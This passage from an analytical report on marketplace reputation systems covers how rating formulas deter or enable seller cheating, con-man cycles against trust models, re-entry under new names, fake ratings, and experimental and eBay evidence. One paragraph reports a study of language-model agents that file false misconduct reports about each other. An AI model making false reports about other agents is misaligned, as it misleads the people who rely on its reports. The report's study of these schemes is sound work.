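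This second feature matters because lower future prices can punish a seller only up to a limit. In the running example, an honest seller with a perfect score can expect later profits worth 5.7 today. A seller who can close the account can't lose more than that, however far the score falls. Cheating on an item worth more than about eight times the usual value is therefore profitable under every scoring rule, and a marketplace has to protect such sales some other way.

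Weighting by value can also make fake ratings more expensive. In *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces*, Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2019) simulated 1,000 traders, including scammers who praised each other after many small purchases. When honest traders' purchases were 100 times as large as the scammers', the score reduced the share of honest traders' money lost to scams from 0.06% to 0.04%. When they were ten times as large, the share rose to 0.08%. These figures are for a retention factor of 0.5, which did better overall than 0.1 or 0.9. The simulation tested how well the score identifies scammers but not whether it would deter them, because the scammers never changed their behaviour.

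### What honest sellers pay

All these penalties also fall on honest sellers who get a bad rating by mistake. Under the two-rate rule with factors of 0.85 and 0.4, one mistaken negative rating lowers a perfect score to −0.2, and the seller needs 16 honest sales to get back above 0.9.

| Retention factor | Cost of cheating once from a perfect score | Honest sales needed to pass 0.9 again | Honest seller's average score with 5% mistaken negatives |
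|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 always | 1.5 | 7 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 always | 1.8 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 0.85 after honesty, 0.4 after cheating | 5.9 | 16 | 0.65 |

The last column is the most worrying because, under the two-rate rule, each mistake does far more damage than an honest sale can repair. With a single λ, mistakes lower an honest seller's average score by the same amount whatever λ is. Honest delivery costs 0.70 in the running example, so a seller whose average price is 0.65 loses money on average. Honesty stops being profitable once about 4% of honest sales receive a negative rating.

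A single mistake can make closing the account a seller's better choice. Once the score falls to −0.2, rebuilding it takes so many unprofitable sales that the seller would end up with a slight net loss. Fan and colleagues chose their factors in a simulation where every rating was accurate, and they acknowledge that a real system must filter out errors. A marketplace with imperfect ratings would need a milder second factor, or would have to check each complaint before applying the harsh one.

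A fixed asymmetry also has a weakness in the other direction, because a seller who cheats at a steady rate settles at a steady average score. Under the rule above, a seller who cheats on one sale in ten averages about 0.38. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found the same kind of plateau in scores for language-model agents that report each other's misconduct. These scores add up all true and false reports, and old reports never lose weight. If a false report counts three times as much as a true one, an agent whose reports are half false settles at a reliability of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

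They therefore made each false report count for more than the previous one, so that an agent's score keeps falling as long as it keeps making false reports. This version did better than equal weighting in 10 of the 12 settings they tested. However, their simulations lasted only 15 rounds, and over a long career the same rule would steadily lower the scores of honest agents who make occasional mistakes, unless old reports also lost weight over time. If a true report has a weight of 1, the first false report has a weight of 3, and each later false report weighs 3 more than the last, an agent who is wrong 1% of the time has a reliability of about 0.86 after 1,000 reports but only 0.40 after 10,000.

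### When to delete a bad rating

The two-rate rule gives bad ratings more influence than good ones. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021) reach a related conclusion in *Memory and Markets* without relying on deterrence. In their model, sellers become good or bad at random. Buyers pay what they expect an item to be worth and leave accurate feedback.

If the average seller isn't good enough to be worth buying from, keeping records forever eventually ends all trade.

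1. Every good seller turns bad sooner or later, and the next buyer leaves a negative rating.
2. As time passes, buyers think it more likely that the seller has become good again, but their estimate never rises above the average for all sellers.
3. That average is too low to justify a purchase, so nobody buys from the seller again and nobody finds out whether the seller has improved.

Deleting old negative ratings solves this by putting sellers who may have recovered in the same unrated group as sellers with no record. The marketplace must keep negative ratings long enough for the unrated group to be worth buying from. It must also delete positive ratings sooner than negative ones. Otherwise, good sellers with visible praise would leave the unrated group and its average quality would fall.

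Suppose a good item is worth 2 to buyers, a bad one is worth nothing, and both cost 1 to supply. Four sellers in ten are good, each seller's quality is redrawn once a year on average, and each gets about ten chances to trade a year. Trade can then survive if negative ratings stay visible for at least 19 days, and it is best to delete them after about eight months.

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo show that the result can hold when sellers must work to become good, provided the effort isn't too costly. But they also note that Elul and Gottardi, who study how credit records affect borrowers' effort, recommend the opposite, which is to forget defaults and keep repayments forever. The recommendations differ because Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo want buyers to keep testing sellers whose quality may have changed, while in reputation models the record is mainly meant to influence effort.

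### Ratings designed to motivate

The rules so far are for tuning a particular kind of score. Hörner and Lambert instead ask which of all possible ratings draws the most effort. They use the career model described earlier, except that employers see only a rating, set by a rater who observes every output.

Their simplest example about old and new output has three periods. Ability is fixed with variance Σ, and luck and the cost of effort are as before. Before period 2 the rater reports the first output. Before period 3 the rater reports a mixture:

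rating = w × first output + (1 − w) × second output

Nobody works in the last period because no later wage depends on that work. The rater chooses w to maximize total effort in the first two periods.

1. An extra unit of effort in period 2 raises the final rating by 1 − w, and the worker benefits one period later.
2. An extra unit in period 1 raises it by w, but the worker waits two periods for the benefit. Together, these two effects are worth δ × (1 − w + δw) for each unit by which the wage responds to the rating.
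3. The wage responds by Σ/(Σ + w² + (1 − w)²). This is largest when w is one half, because equal weights average out luck best.
4. An impatient worker responds more to a rating that emphasises recent output, which favours a smaller w.

The best compromise is

w = 1/(1 − δ) − √(((1 + δ²)/(1 − δ)² + Σ)/2)

The table uses a discount factor of 0.5. "Equal weights" is what employers would use themselves if they could see both outputs.

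| Variance of ability (Σ) | Best weight on first output | Best weight on second output | Total effort with equal weights | Total effort with best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.55 | 1.55 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

In the last row, good work in period 1 lowers the rating in period 3. When ability varies a lot, the first output mostly reflects the worker's ability. Subtracting part of that output removes some of the effect of ability, so the rating depends more on recent effort. First-period effort falls from 0.56 to 0.34, but second-period effort rises from 0.24 to 0.58. Firms do something similar when they judge managers against the previous year's results.

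The weight on the first output turns negative when Σ exceeds (1 + δ)/(1 − δ). This threshold is 3 when δ is 0.5 and 39 when δ is 0.95, so when workers are patient, the weight turns negative only if differences in ability are very large.

### Two rates of forgetting at once

The main theorem covers an endless career in which the worker's ability drifts randomly but tends to return to its average. Time is continuous, with units chosen so that ability returns to its average at rate 1. The worker discounts the future at rate r. An employer who saw all past output and used it correctly would discount old output at rate κ, which is higher when output reveals more about ability.

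The best rating gives output from t units of time ago a weight proportional to

e^(−κt) + √r × (1 − √r)/(κ − √r) × e^(−rt)

This is the sum of two exponentially fading parts. The first fades at the rate suited to estimating ability accurately, and the second fades at the worker's discount rate. For a patient worker, the second part is positive and lasts a long time, so effort today keeps benefiting the worker. When √r is between 1 and κ, the second part is negative. With κ = 4 and r = 3, for example, a good result raises the rating for about 0.6 units of time and lowers it afterwards.

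An EWMA has only one rate. Hörner and Lambert show that the best rate is κ√r, a compromise between accuracy and the worker's patience. They also show that an EWMA at this rate draws more effort than any moving window. Their formulas can be used to calculate how much the second part adds. The following figures assume κ = 4, and the efficient level of effort is 1.

| Rating | Effort of a patient worker (r = 0.1) | Effort of an impatient worker (r = 3) |
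|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of ability | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Best EWMA | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Best sum of two exponentials | 1.00 | 0.46 |

A well-chosen EWMA is almost as good as the best possible rating for the impatient worker, while the second part adds about a quarter for the patient one.

This advantage depends on keeping old ratings secret. If employers can see the whole history of ratings and output is the rater's only information, the best the rater can do is reveal the true estimate of ability. Most marketplace scores are public, and an EWMA is particularly easy to reverse because anyone who knows λ and the score before and after a sale can work out the latest rating. The two-part rating therefore suits a confidential staff appraisal better than a seller's profile.

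Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, extends the question to colleagues whose abilities are related. In the paper's two-period model, full disclosure is best with a single worker, because there is no older output to weigh against newer output. With several workers, employers also learn about each one from the others' results, and full disclosure is no longer best when ratings are confidential. Confidential ratings draw more effort than public ones but leave average wages the same, so organisations prefer confidential ratings and workers prefer public ones.

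Hörner and Lambert rely on strong assumptions. Ability and luck follow bell curves, effort simply adds to ability, and employers compete for workers and don't mind risk. The rater wants only to encourage effort and never breaks the announced rule. At the start, workers know no more about their own ability than employers do, which rules out a seller who opens an account intending to cheat. Workers can't return under a new name, and the model has no equivalent of an unusually expensive sale.

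Hörner and Lambert's rating is also linear, so it gives good and bad surprises equal weight. They prove that no other rating can draw more effort, as long as effort depends only on time and not on past results. So in their setting, a score that falls faster than it rises has no advantage. The two-rate rule works in Fan and colleagues' simulations because buyers there pay the price the score implies. But employers in Hörner and Lambert's model know how the rating is calculated, and would allow for the harsher treatment of bad results when setting wages.

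## How agents cheat over time under each scheme

Many buyers set a minimum score and treat all sellers who meet it alike, rather than paying in proportion to the score. Suppose buyers in the running example pay the full price of 1 to any seller with a score of at least 0.6 and refuse to deal with anyone else. A total has no equivalent of 0.6, so its minimum here is 60 points. The table shows how much a seller who has made 100 honest trades can then cheat under each scheme.

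| Scheme | Cheats in a row | Highest share of cheating in the long run | Worth to the seller today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative score | 40 | one in two | 19.1 |
| Lifetime average | 25 | one in five | 16.8 |
| Average of the last 50 ratings | 10 | one in five | 12.1 |
| EWMA with λ = 0.9, starting from 1 | 2 | one in seven | 8.9 |

The last column is for a seller who can supply shoddy goods at no cost and cheats whenever the score will stay at or above the minimum. Staying honest forever is worth 6, so the seller earns more by cheating under all four schemes, though the gain is smallest under the EWMA. If items differed in value, the seller would save these cheats for the expensive ones.

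Under the lifetime average, 25 cheats after 100 honest trades lower a seller's score to 75/125, or 0.6, the minimum allowed. The limit is always a quarter of the honest trades, so a seller with 1,000 of them can cheat 250 buyers in a row. With a window of 50 ratings, a seller can have at most ten bad ratings in the window, however long the record. Under the EWMA, the first cheat lowers a perfect score to 0.8, the second to 0.62 and the third to 0.458, which is below the minimum.

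The spacing of cheats also matters. Under the window, a seller can cheat ten times in a row, deliver honestly 40 times and begin again. An EWMA penalises cheats more when they come close together. A seller who cheats once in every seven sales keeps a score just above the line, with a low point of 0.617, but one who cheats twice in a row needs 27 honest sales before doing so again. Under the total, a seller can cheat in up to half of all sales, because each honest sale offsets one cheat.

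Lowering λ reduces how often the seller can cheat. At 0.85 the seller can cheat only once in nine sales, and below 0.8 a single bad rating puts even a perfect seller below the minimum score. That would stop the cycle, but it would also permanently shut out an honest seller who received one mistaken rating, because a seller with no buyers gets no new ratings. A marketplace with a strict minimum therefore needs a way for sellers to recover, such as letting bad ratings expire by date or allowing small trial sales.

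### Why cycles pay here

The same EWMA with a linear price would make all of these cycles unprofitable. At λ = 0.9, each lapse would gain the seller 0.70 and cost 1.31, regardless of what comes before or after it, so a seller who cheats ten times would lose 0.61 each time.

With a minimum score, the price is the same for any score from 0.6 to 1, so dropping from 1 to 0.8 doesn't lower it. An honest sale is useful only because it allows the seller to cheat again later. Cheating once in seven sales raises the seller's average profit from 0.30 to 0.40 per sale. Cheating once in five raises it to 0.44, and once in two to 0.65.

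A marketplace can weaken these cycles by rewarding sellers for scoring further above the minimum, for example by ranking them on their exact scores instead of giving everyone above the minimum the same badge. This works only if one rating noticeably changes the score, so it helps little when the score is a lifetime average of thousands of ratings.

### Con men and trust models

In *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (2010), Salehi-Abari and White mathematically analysed a con-man agent that cooperates until its trust score reaches a target, cheats once, and then cooperates until the score is back at the target. The score comes from a trust model, a formula with which one software agent rates another from their dealings. Salehi-Abari and White proved that under four well-known types of trust model, the number of honest acts needed after each cheat never exceeds a fixed limit, so the con man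 can repeat the cycle forever.

In beta-type models without forgetting, a con man needs T/(1 − T) honest acts per cheat to keep his score at a target T, on a scale from 0 to 1. A target of 0.8 on that scale, or 0.6 on the one used here, takes four honest acts per cheat, so he cheats one time in five, as in the table. He doesn't need to know the model's settings to do this.

Yu and Singh's model, much like the two-rate rule, raises trust at one fixed rate and lowers it at another. If each honest act closes a tenth of the gap to full trust and cheating has a weight of 0.2, three honest acts repair each cheat. With weights of 0.025 for honesty and 0.35 for cheating, it takes 18. The con man has to know the weights to time the cycle exactly, but the hundredth cheat takes no more honest acts to repair than the first.

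The third model, Regret, weights recent dealings more heavily. The fourth, FIRE, discounts older dealings exponentially. For a target of 0.8 on the scale from −1 to 1, the con man needs about eight honest acts per cheat when FIRE's discounting is slow and only about five when it is fast. Faster discounting helps the con man here because the victim keeps dealing with him while trust recovers. The results in the table differ because buyers there walk away as soon as the score falls below the line. Fan and colleagues similarly warn that a small λ may encourage sellers to alternate between honesty and cheating. A fast-moving score deters cheating only if a low score hurts the seller before it recovers.

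Salehi-Abari and White also analysed their own model, AER, which resists the cycle. It starts from Yu and Singh's rule, but every cheat permanently reduces the weight on later good behaviour and increases the weight on later bad behaviour. A con man can always recover, but each recovery takes longer than the last. With starting weights of 0.1 and 0.2 and the adjustment rate from their simulations, he needs 4 honest acts to recover from the first cheat by their formula, then 8, 15, 30 and 66 for the next four.

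AER would treat an unlucky honest seller the same way. If 5% of honest sales get a bad rating by mistake, the seller gets one every 20 sales on average. After the fourth, the seller needs 30 sales to recover and will probably get another mistaken rating before then. The model also depends on the con man keeping one name, since a new account would start with the original weights.

The simulations show how trust rises and falls, but they don't test whether the con man gains from the cycle. The simulated victim played tit for tat, copying the con man's last move, so it never acted on the trust score.

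### Watching for a decline

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, built a score that takes account of the direction in which someone's conduct is moving. They designed it for computer networks with no central operator. Time is divided into intervals, and after each one the score is

trust = α × R + β × H + γ × (R − H)

R is the average rating in the latest interval, H is a weighted average over earlier intervals, and R − H is the recent change. Ratings run from 0 to 1. The weight γ is larger when conduct has worsened than when it has improved.

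In one set-up used by Srivatsa and colleagues, α is 0.1, β is 0.9, and γ is 0.05 for an improvement and 0.2 for a decline. An agent with a spotless history who cheats for a whole interval drops from 1 to 0.7. An agent with an entirely bad history who behaves perfectly for one interval rises only from 0 to 0.15. Srivatsa and colleagues recommend a γ for declines larger than β, so this set-up penalises declines less than they advise.

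In a simulated network of 1,024 participants, the dishonest ones switched between good and bad conduct every ten time units. The penalty for cheating was the average amount by which a cheater's conduct exceeded its trust score, so good behaviour not yet reflected in the score raised the penalty and undeserved trust lowered it. With histories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals, the penalties were in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. With a simpler score that made no allowance for changing conduct, the penalty was close to zero.

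A cheater who knows how much history the scheme counts can match the cycle of good and bad behavior to it, so that the bad stretch drops out of the record just in time. Srivatsa and colleagues compared four patterns of cheating and found that regular switching had the lowest cost to the cheater. Gradual swings cost 1.36 times as much, and switching at random intervals cost 2.28 times as much.

A longer rating history makes cheating harder, but it takes more space to store. TrustGuard therefore keeps a summary that is coarser for older ratings, so eight numbers cover about 256 intervals. The first number is the latest rating. Each of the others is an EWMA of the number before it, with retention factors that start at 0.5 and 0.75 and end at 0.992. After a participant had cheated for 100 time units, a ten-interval history lost all record of it within ten more intervals, but the eight-number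 summary still reflected some of it.

In TrustGuard, the change term makes an agent's score fall quickly when it cheats, and the long history makes the score recover slowly, whereas a single EWMA uses the same λ for both. But TrustGuard's cost measure leaves out prices and discounting, so these results rank the settings but don't show that honesty is the better choice under any of them.

### Cheating before the ratings arrive

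In the cases so far, each rating has reached the next buyer in time. If ratings arrive late, a seller can cheat many buyers at the old score, and the EWMA's limit of two cheats in a row no longer applies. Delay also makes a linear price a weaker deterrent, because the punishment comes later. In the running example with λ = 0.9, honesty is still the better choice if ratings are up to 12 sales late. At λ = 0.97, a delay of one sale is enough to make cheating pay.

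Sirur and Muller (2022), in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, simulated 400 users who pass on news about one attacker through a social network. Each user keeps a running total and refuses to deal once the cheats they have heard of outnumber the honest deals by five. If news travelled instantly, an attacker who only cheated could cheat five times in total. An attacker much faster than the news could cheat every user five times, or 2,000 times in total. The number of cheats rose most steeply when the attacker acted about as often as all the users together exchanged news.

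Attackers gained very little by scattering honest deals among their cheats. At the highest speed, 64 honest deals allowed about 64 more cheats. The order of the deals mattered far more, and the most successful attackers completed all their honest deals first, waited for news of those deals to reach everyone, and then began to cheat. After 64 honest deals, each of the 400 users would tolerate 69 cheats, for a maximum of 27,600. The fastest attackers came close to that maximum if they waited long enough. Sirur and Muller call the attack an exit strategy because nobody will deal with the attacker afterwards.

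Some of these attackers acted implausibly fast, more than a thousand times as often as the whole network exchanged news. Sirur and Muller think the attack is realistic where news takes days or weeks to spread, but they caution that the results may not apply directly to a central marketplace such as eBay. They suggest defending against the attack by shortening the delay and limiting how fast anyone can trade. A marketplace could limit trading by capping the number of sales a seller may have awaiting delivery, or by holding the buyer's money until the goods arrive.

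Kerr and Cohen tested a similar attack in a simulated marketplace with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. Of the sellers, 250 were honest, 250 cheated at random half the time, and 250 followed a plan. Buyers learned 14 days after a sale whether the seller had cheated them. Under the beta reputation system, the random cheaters earned 63% of an honest seller's profit, so the system worked as intended.

Kerr and Cohen tested a plan in which sellers were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then opened new accounts. Under the beta system, these sellers made 59% of an honest seller's profit, because after the first round buyers knew some reliable sellers and preferred them to newcomers. Under a system based on Yu and Singh's work, they made 270% of an honest seller's profit. Kerr and Cohen didn't try to find the best values for the 45 and 15 days, and they report a single example run for each system,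 though they say results varied little between runs.

### The last sale

No scoring rule can deter cheating on a seller's last sale, because no later price depends on it, and the trouble usually starts sooner. Fan and colleagues analyse a seller who plans to abandon an identity on a date that buyers don't know. (If buyers knew it, trade would unravel from the last sale back to the first, as it does when they work out a lifetime average's threshold.)

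By their Proposition 3, such a seller is more likely to cheat under a cumulative score than one who never leaves. With K sales left, an extra point is worth at most a fraction 1 − δ^K of its usual maximum. In the running example, that fraction is 40% with ten sales left. On the price curve R/(R + 10), a point is then worth too little to deter cheating once the score passes about 5, rather than about 13.

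Proposition 4 says the same about the lifetime average. At sale t, with K sales to come, the condition for honesty is

δ × v × (1/t + δ/(t + 1) + … + δ^(K−1)/(t + K − 1)) ≥ g/2

Each term shrinks as the seller's record grows, and fewer terms remain as the seller nears the end. A seller who never plans to leave is honest for the first 39 sales, while one who plans to leave after 30 sales is honest for the first 19 and cheats on the last 11.

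Windows have the same problem. With a window of 50 ratings, the punishment for cheating is only just enough to keep a permanent seller honest, so a seller with a planned exit cheats on the last 50 sales, when part of the punishment would come after the exit. A window of 19 ratings limits this to the last nine sales. An EWMA with λ = 0.9 is as steady as the 19-rating window but limits cheating to the last five sales, because each bad rating lowers the next few prices by more.

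Deterring the final cheat requires a penalty outside the score. A marketplace could hold a deposit, or part of each payment, until the last buyers have had time to complain. The amount must exceed what the seller would gain by cheating on all the sales for which the score no longer deters cheating. Honest sellers would also have to do without the money until then.

### Returning under a new name

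Propositions 3 and 4 account for the seller having fewer future sales to worry about, but they leave out what the seller would earn from a new account. If new names are free, a seller can keep opening accounts indefinitely and cheat on the first sale of each, always at the newcomer's price. In the running example, an honest seller with a perfect score earns 0.30 per sale, so the cheating seller earns more under any scoring rule that lets newcomers charge more than 0.30.

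The actual limit on a newcomer's starting score is lower, because an honest newcomer also has to work up to a perfect score. Under an EWMA with λ = 0.632, newcomers can start at up to 0.20 before re-entry becomes more profitable than honesty. At λ = 0.9, an honest agent who starts from zero loses money over its career even if re-entry is impossible.

A plain average makes re-entry especially easy, because one honest sale gives the new account a perfect score. Re-entry is harder under a total, where every new account has to build its score from zero. The beta system's cautious starting score also makes it harder.

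Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, argue that distrust of newcomers is the natural result of letting people change names freely. In their model, many players meet in random pairs, and each stays for a limited time. Players can change their names, and they occasionally make mistakes. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players, because a cheat who takes a new name then has to go through that treatment again.

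Treating newcomers badly is wasteful, because most of them may have done nothing wrong. But Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation. If a community treated strangers well, cheats could return under new names and get the same treatment.

Entry fees allow people to trust newcomers, but they also keep out those who expect to earn little. If λ is 0.9 and newcomers start with a score of 0.5, a fee of about 0.78 makes staying honest more profitable than repeatedly opening an account and cheating until its reputation is used up. That fee is slightly more than the gain from one cheat and about 30% of what an honest career is worth to a newcomer.

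Another option is to give each person one free name that they cannot replace. Fan and colleagues prefer this because a higher price for new names would discourage sellers from joining the market. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, note that a central authority can make sure each person gets only one name, but that the system then depends on that authority.

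Dellarocas reaches a similar conclusion about dues in the model where buyers correctly predict how sellers will behave. If newcomers start with a clean record, a seller who gets a bad rating will return under a new name. No one then has a reason to avoid bad ratings, so every seller cheats and buyers bid accordingly. Starting newcomers with the worst possible record, in which all N ratings in the window are negative, prevents this because a new name can never improve a seller's position.

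This lowers the value of a newcomer's career by N × g/(δ × (β − α)), where α is the chance that an honest sale goes wrong and β is the chance that a dishonest one does. In the earlier example, 5% of honest sales and all dishonest ones go wrong, and a career that starts with a clean record is worth 4.26. Starting with the worst record reduces that to 3.49 if buyers see one rating and to 0.39 if they see five. When buyers see one rating, the first buyer bids only 0.17, although honest delivery costs 0.70.

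The number of ratings does not affect efficiency when sellers must keep their names. When they can change names freely, a single rating is strictly best, and Dellarocas proves that publishing the whole history would do no better. The paper suggests that eBay consider starting new members with a few negative ratings. Real newcomers might go elsewhere, which the model cannot include because it has only one seller.

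Kerr and Cohen simulated sellers who never delivered anything and kept opening new accounts. These sellers earned 229% of an honest seller's profit under the beta system and 292% under Basic Trunits, which gives newcomers a free starting balance. They earned 5,573% under a system in which buyers relied only on their own experience. Part of this success came from offering every product for sale, including ones they couldn't supply. With so many false offers, buyers rarely found honest sellers to return to.

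Even sellers who always delivered gained by listing the same goods under many accounts. They won more of the sales and earned three to five times an honest seller's profit. Accounts were free in these simulations and the marketplace did not check identities, so the figures show how much the scoring rules depend on some outside limit on accounts.

### Bought and fake ratings

A seller who can buy good ratings doesn't need honest sales to recover from cheating. The next table again uses the minimum score of 0.6 (60 points for the total). Its last column shows how many fake bad ratings a rival would need to push a seller with 100 honest trades below that minimum.

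| Scheme | Fake good ratings to cover one cheat | How long a fake rating lasts | Fake bad ratings to exclude an honest seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative score | 1 | forever | 41 |
| Lifetime average | 4 | forever, but with less and less weight | 26 |
| Average of the last 50 ratings | 4 | 50 ratings | 11 |
| EWMA with λ = 0.9 | 6 | loses half its weight in about 7 ratings | 3 |

The EWMA makes cheating hardest to hide, but it also leaves honest sellers most exposed to slander. Hoffman and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which a score that reacts strongly to bad ratings punishes misconduct quickly but gives false accusers more power. Three bad ratings lower the score by the same amount whether the buyers were cheated or are lying.

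The usual first defence is to accept ratings only for completed sales. Fake buyers can still make real purchases, but each rating then costs them the marketplace's fees. In the running example, a seller who cheats on every genuine sale and makes up for it with ratings from fake sales does better than an honest seller if a fake rating costs less than 0.70 under the total, 0.175 under the averages or about 0.117 under the EWMA. A fee high enough to protect an EWMA can therefore be far too low to protect a total.

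In a network without a central operator, TrustGuard requires both sides to exchange signed proof of a transaction before it takes place. This stops people from rating someone they have never dealt with, but two conspirators can still sign proofs for each other. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore give more weight to raters whose ratings of other participants match the user's own experience. In their simulations, the error in a plain average of ratings rose almost in proportion to the share of dishonest participants, while the weighted score stayed accurate even when many of them worked together.

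The filter works only if raters and users have dealt with some of the same people, and occasional buyers in a large marketplace may have no sellers in common. A marketplace can also search its records for groups of accounts that mostly praise each other. Hoffman and colleagues point out that finding such groups exactly is computationally hard, so existing methods use approximations. Conspirators can make themselves harder to find by sometimes trading honestly with outsiders.

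## What laboratory markets and marketplace data show

The modelled sellers discussed so far cheat whenever cheating is more profitable, but real people are less predictable. Economists have studied them in laboratories, where they can control what buyers know, and in eBay's records of real sales.

### Strangers, feedback and partners

*How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) compared three small markets at Penn State University. In each round, a buyer and a seller started with 35 cents each, and the buyer could keep the money or send it to the seller. If the seller then shipped the item, both ended the round with 50 cents. If the seller shipped nothing, the seller ended with 70 cents and the buyer with none. An honest sale therefore earned the seller 15 cents more than no sale, and cheating earned another 20.

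Each market had 48 students and ran for 30 rounds. Everyone was the seller in half the rounds and knew when the game would end. In the strangers market, buyers knew nothing about sellers and never met the same one twice. The feedback market used the same matching but showed buyers how often the seller had shipped, with a round-by-round list. The computer recorded every decision, so the feedback was complete and accurate. In the partners market, the same two people dealt with each other throughout.

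| | Strangers | Feedback | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds in which the buyer bought | 37% | 56% | 83% |
| Same, when the seller had no record yet | 65% | 77% | 93% |
| Participants who earned less than if nobody had traded | 16 | 0 | 2 |

With feedback, buyers bought one and a half times as often as among strangers and sellers delivered nearly twice as often, so completed trades were 2.8 times as common. Partners still completed 1.8 times as many trades as people in the feedback market.

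Standard game theory predicts no difference between those last two markets, because a seller should care only that some future buyer will know about a cheat, not which one. Bolton and colleagues found two reasons why which buyer knew did matter.

In a feedback market, somebody has to test new sellers. Buying from a seller with no record returned 31 cents on average, less than the 35 cents a buyer earned by not buying. Since a delivered item was worth 50 cents, about 62% of these sellers must have delivered, and a buyer needed 70% to break even. Buying from a seller who had shipped their last order returned 40 cents, so a buyer did best to let someone else try a new seller first. A buyer with a fixed partner has to do the testing but gets all the benefit of what it reveals.

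The other reason is that cheated buyers became wary of other sellers too. When a seller had shipped the last order, buyers bought about 67% of the time if their own last purchase had arrived, but only about 58% of the time if their last seller had cheated them. Part of the harm from cheating therefore fell on other sellers, whereas between partners all of it fell on the seller who cheated.

The punishment that reached cheating sellers was modest. Buyers bought 65% of the time from a seller who had shipped the last order and 33% of the time from one who hadn't. At 33%, a cheating seller waits about three rounds as a seller for the next order and loses about 15 cents compared with an honest seller, but gains 20 cents by cheating. This rough estimate leaves out any effect beyond the next order, but it suggests that the incentive to be honest was not overwhelming.

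Trust fell quickly among strangers, slowly in the feedback market and hardly at all between partners. In the last two rounds it collapsed in both the feedback and partner markets, as theory predicts when sellers have few or no future sales to protect. A few sellers still shipped, although honesty could no longer earn them anything.

Buyers also discounted old ratings themselves, without a formula. In Bolton and colleagues' estimates for the feedback market, a failure on the seller's latest order weighed about five times as much as an older failure and took about ten older deliveries to offset. They advise marketplaces not to rely on a cumulative measure alone, partly because it hides the recent conduct that buyers care about.

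### After the first negative

In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) followed individual eBay sellers over time. A seller's weekly sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. Four weeks of that decline would leave weekly sales about 40% lower than if the earlier growth had continued.

eBay sellers received later negative ratings 25% faster than their first, but the later ones did much less damage. This is evidence against Fan and colleagues' assumption that each further negative would do more damage. The first may have hurt sellers most because it ended a perfect percentage. After that, they had less reason to avoid another.

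The faster arrival of later negatives fits this account. In the model in Cabral and Hortacsu's earlier working paper of the same title (2004), a seller makes less effort after a first negative lowers their reputation. In Dellarocas's equilibrium, too, sellers with more negatives are honest less often. An EWMA with a linear price would not produce this pattern, because a seller with a damaged score would have as much to lose as before. But later negatives could also arrive faster because a supplier or courier starts to let the seller down, or because buyers complain more readily about someone who already has a complaint on record.

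Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and that sellers received more negatives just before leaving than over their lifetimes. Some were probably cheating on their last sales, which every scheme allows, while others may have left because of the bad ratings. Sales records alone can't easily distinguish these cases, because a seller who decides to leave and one whose business is failing both end with a run of complaints.

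The working paper mentions that a future seller could build a record more easily by collecting positive ratings on purchases, because eBay combined the ratings members received as buyers with those they received as sellers. This is another weakness of a total that counts every positive rating equally.

### The rule change of May 2008

eBay once let sellers rate buyers as freely as buyers rated sellers, and sellers used this to punish complaints. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, examined sales of electronics. When a buyer left a negative or neutral rating first, the seller answered with one 37% of the time. After a positive rating, the figure was 0.04%. Sellers who rated first left a bad rating only 1.17% of the time, so retaliation is a better explanation than sales that had simply gone badly for both sides.

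Buyers had reason to worry about this, because many also sold things and a poor percentage could make sellers refuse to deal with them. Some buyers waited to complain until the rating period had almost ended, when the seller was less likely to respond in time. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels also documented this trading of ratings in 2013.

eBay responded in two steps. In May 2007 it added detailed seller ratings, which let buyers award one to five stars in four categories. Sellers saw only a twelve-month average, so they couldn't tell who had given them a low mark. A year later, eBay stopped sellers from leaving buyers anything but a positive rating. (Airbnb chose another solution and hid each side's review until the other had written one.)

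Complaints rose briefly after the 2008 change because of sales made before it, then fell, even though the change had made it easier for buyers to complain. Either sellers were behaving better or buyers were dealing with better sellers. Two groups of economists studied the change and reached different conclusions.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, concluded that sellers had improved. They followed about 15,000 eBay members who were selling in five categories in May 2007, and measured conduct with the detailed ratings because the 2008 change did not alter that system. The published figure was a twelve-month average, which made even a sudden improvement look gradual, so they used it to work out the change in new ratings.

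Sellers' average score rose by 0.058 stars from 4.706. That is small on a five-star scale, but scores were so close together that it could lift a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers in the worse half improved by 0.090 stars and those in the better half by 0.032. Klein and colleagues found no significant rise in sellers' exit rate and no significant fall in the activity of those who stayed.

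Klein and colleagues also read 470 negative comments from before the change. Poor communication came up in 43% of them and missing items in 38%, followed by poor condition, slow shipping and unfair shipping charges. They argue that sellers could fix most of these problems cheaply, which would explain why sellers improved instead of leaving the market.

### Better conduct or better sellers

Hui and colleagues used eBay's records of every electronics sale from July 2007 to July 2009. They attribute 49 to 77% of the improvement to selection, meaning that bad sellers left or lost business to better ones.

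Their method weights the share of each seller's sales that go wrong by that seller's market share. In their example, one seller has 40% of the market and 10% of its sales go wrong. The other has 60% of the market and 5% of its sales go wrong, so the overall rate is 7%. After a policy change, the first seller's rate is still 10%, but its market share falls to 20%. The second seller's rate falls to 1% and its market share rises to 80%, which brings the overall rate down to 2.8%.

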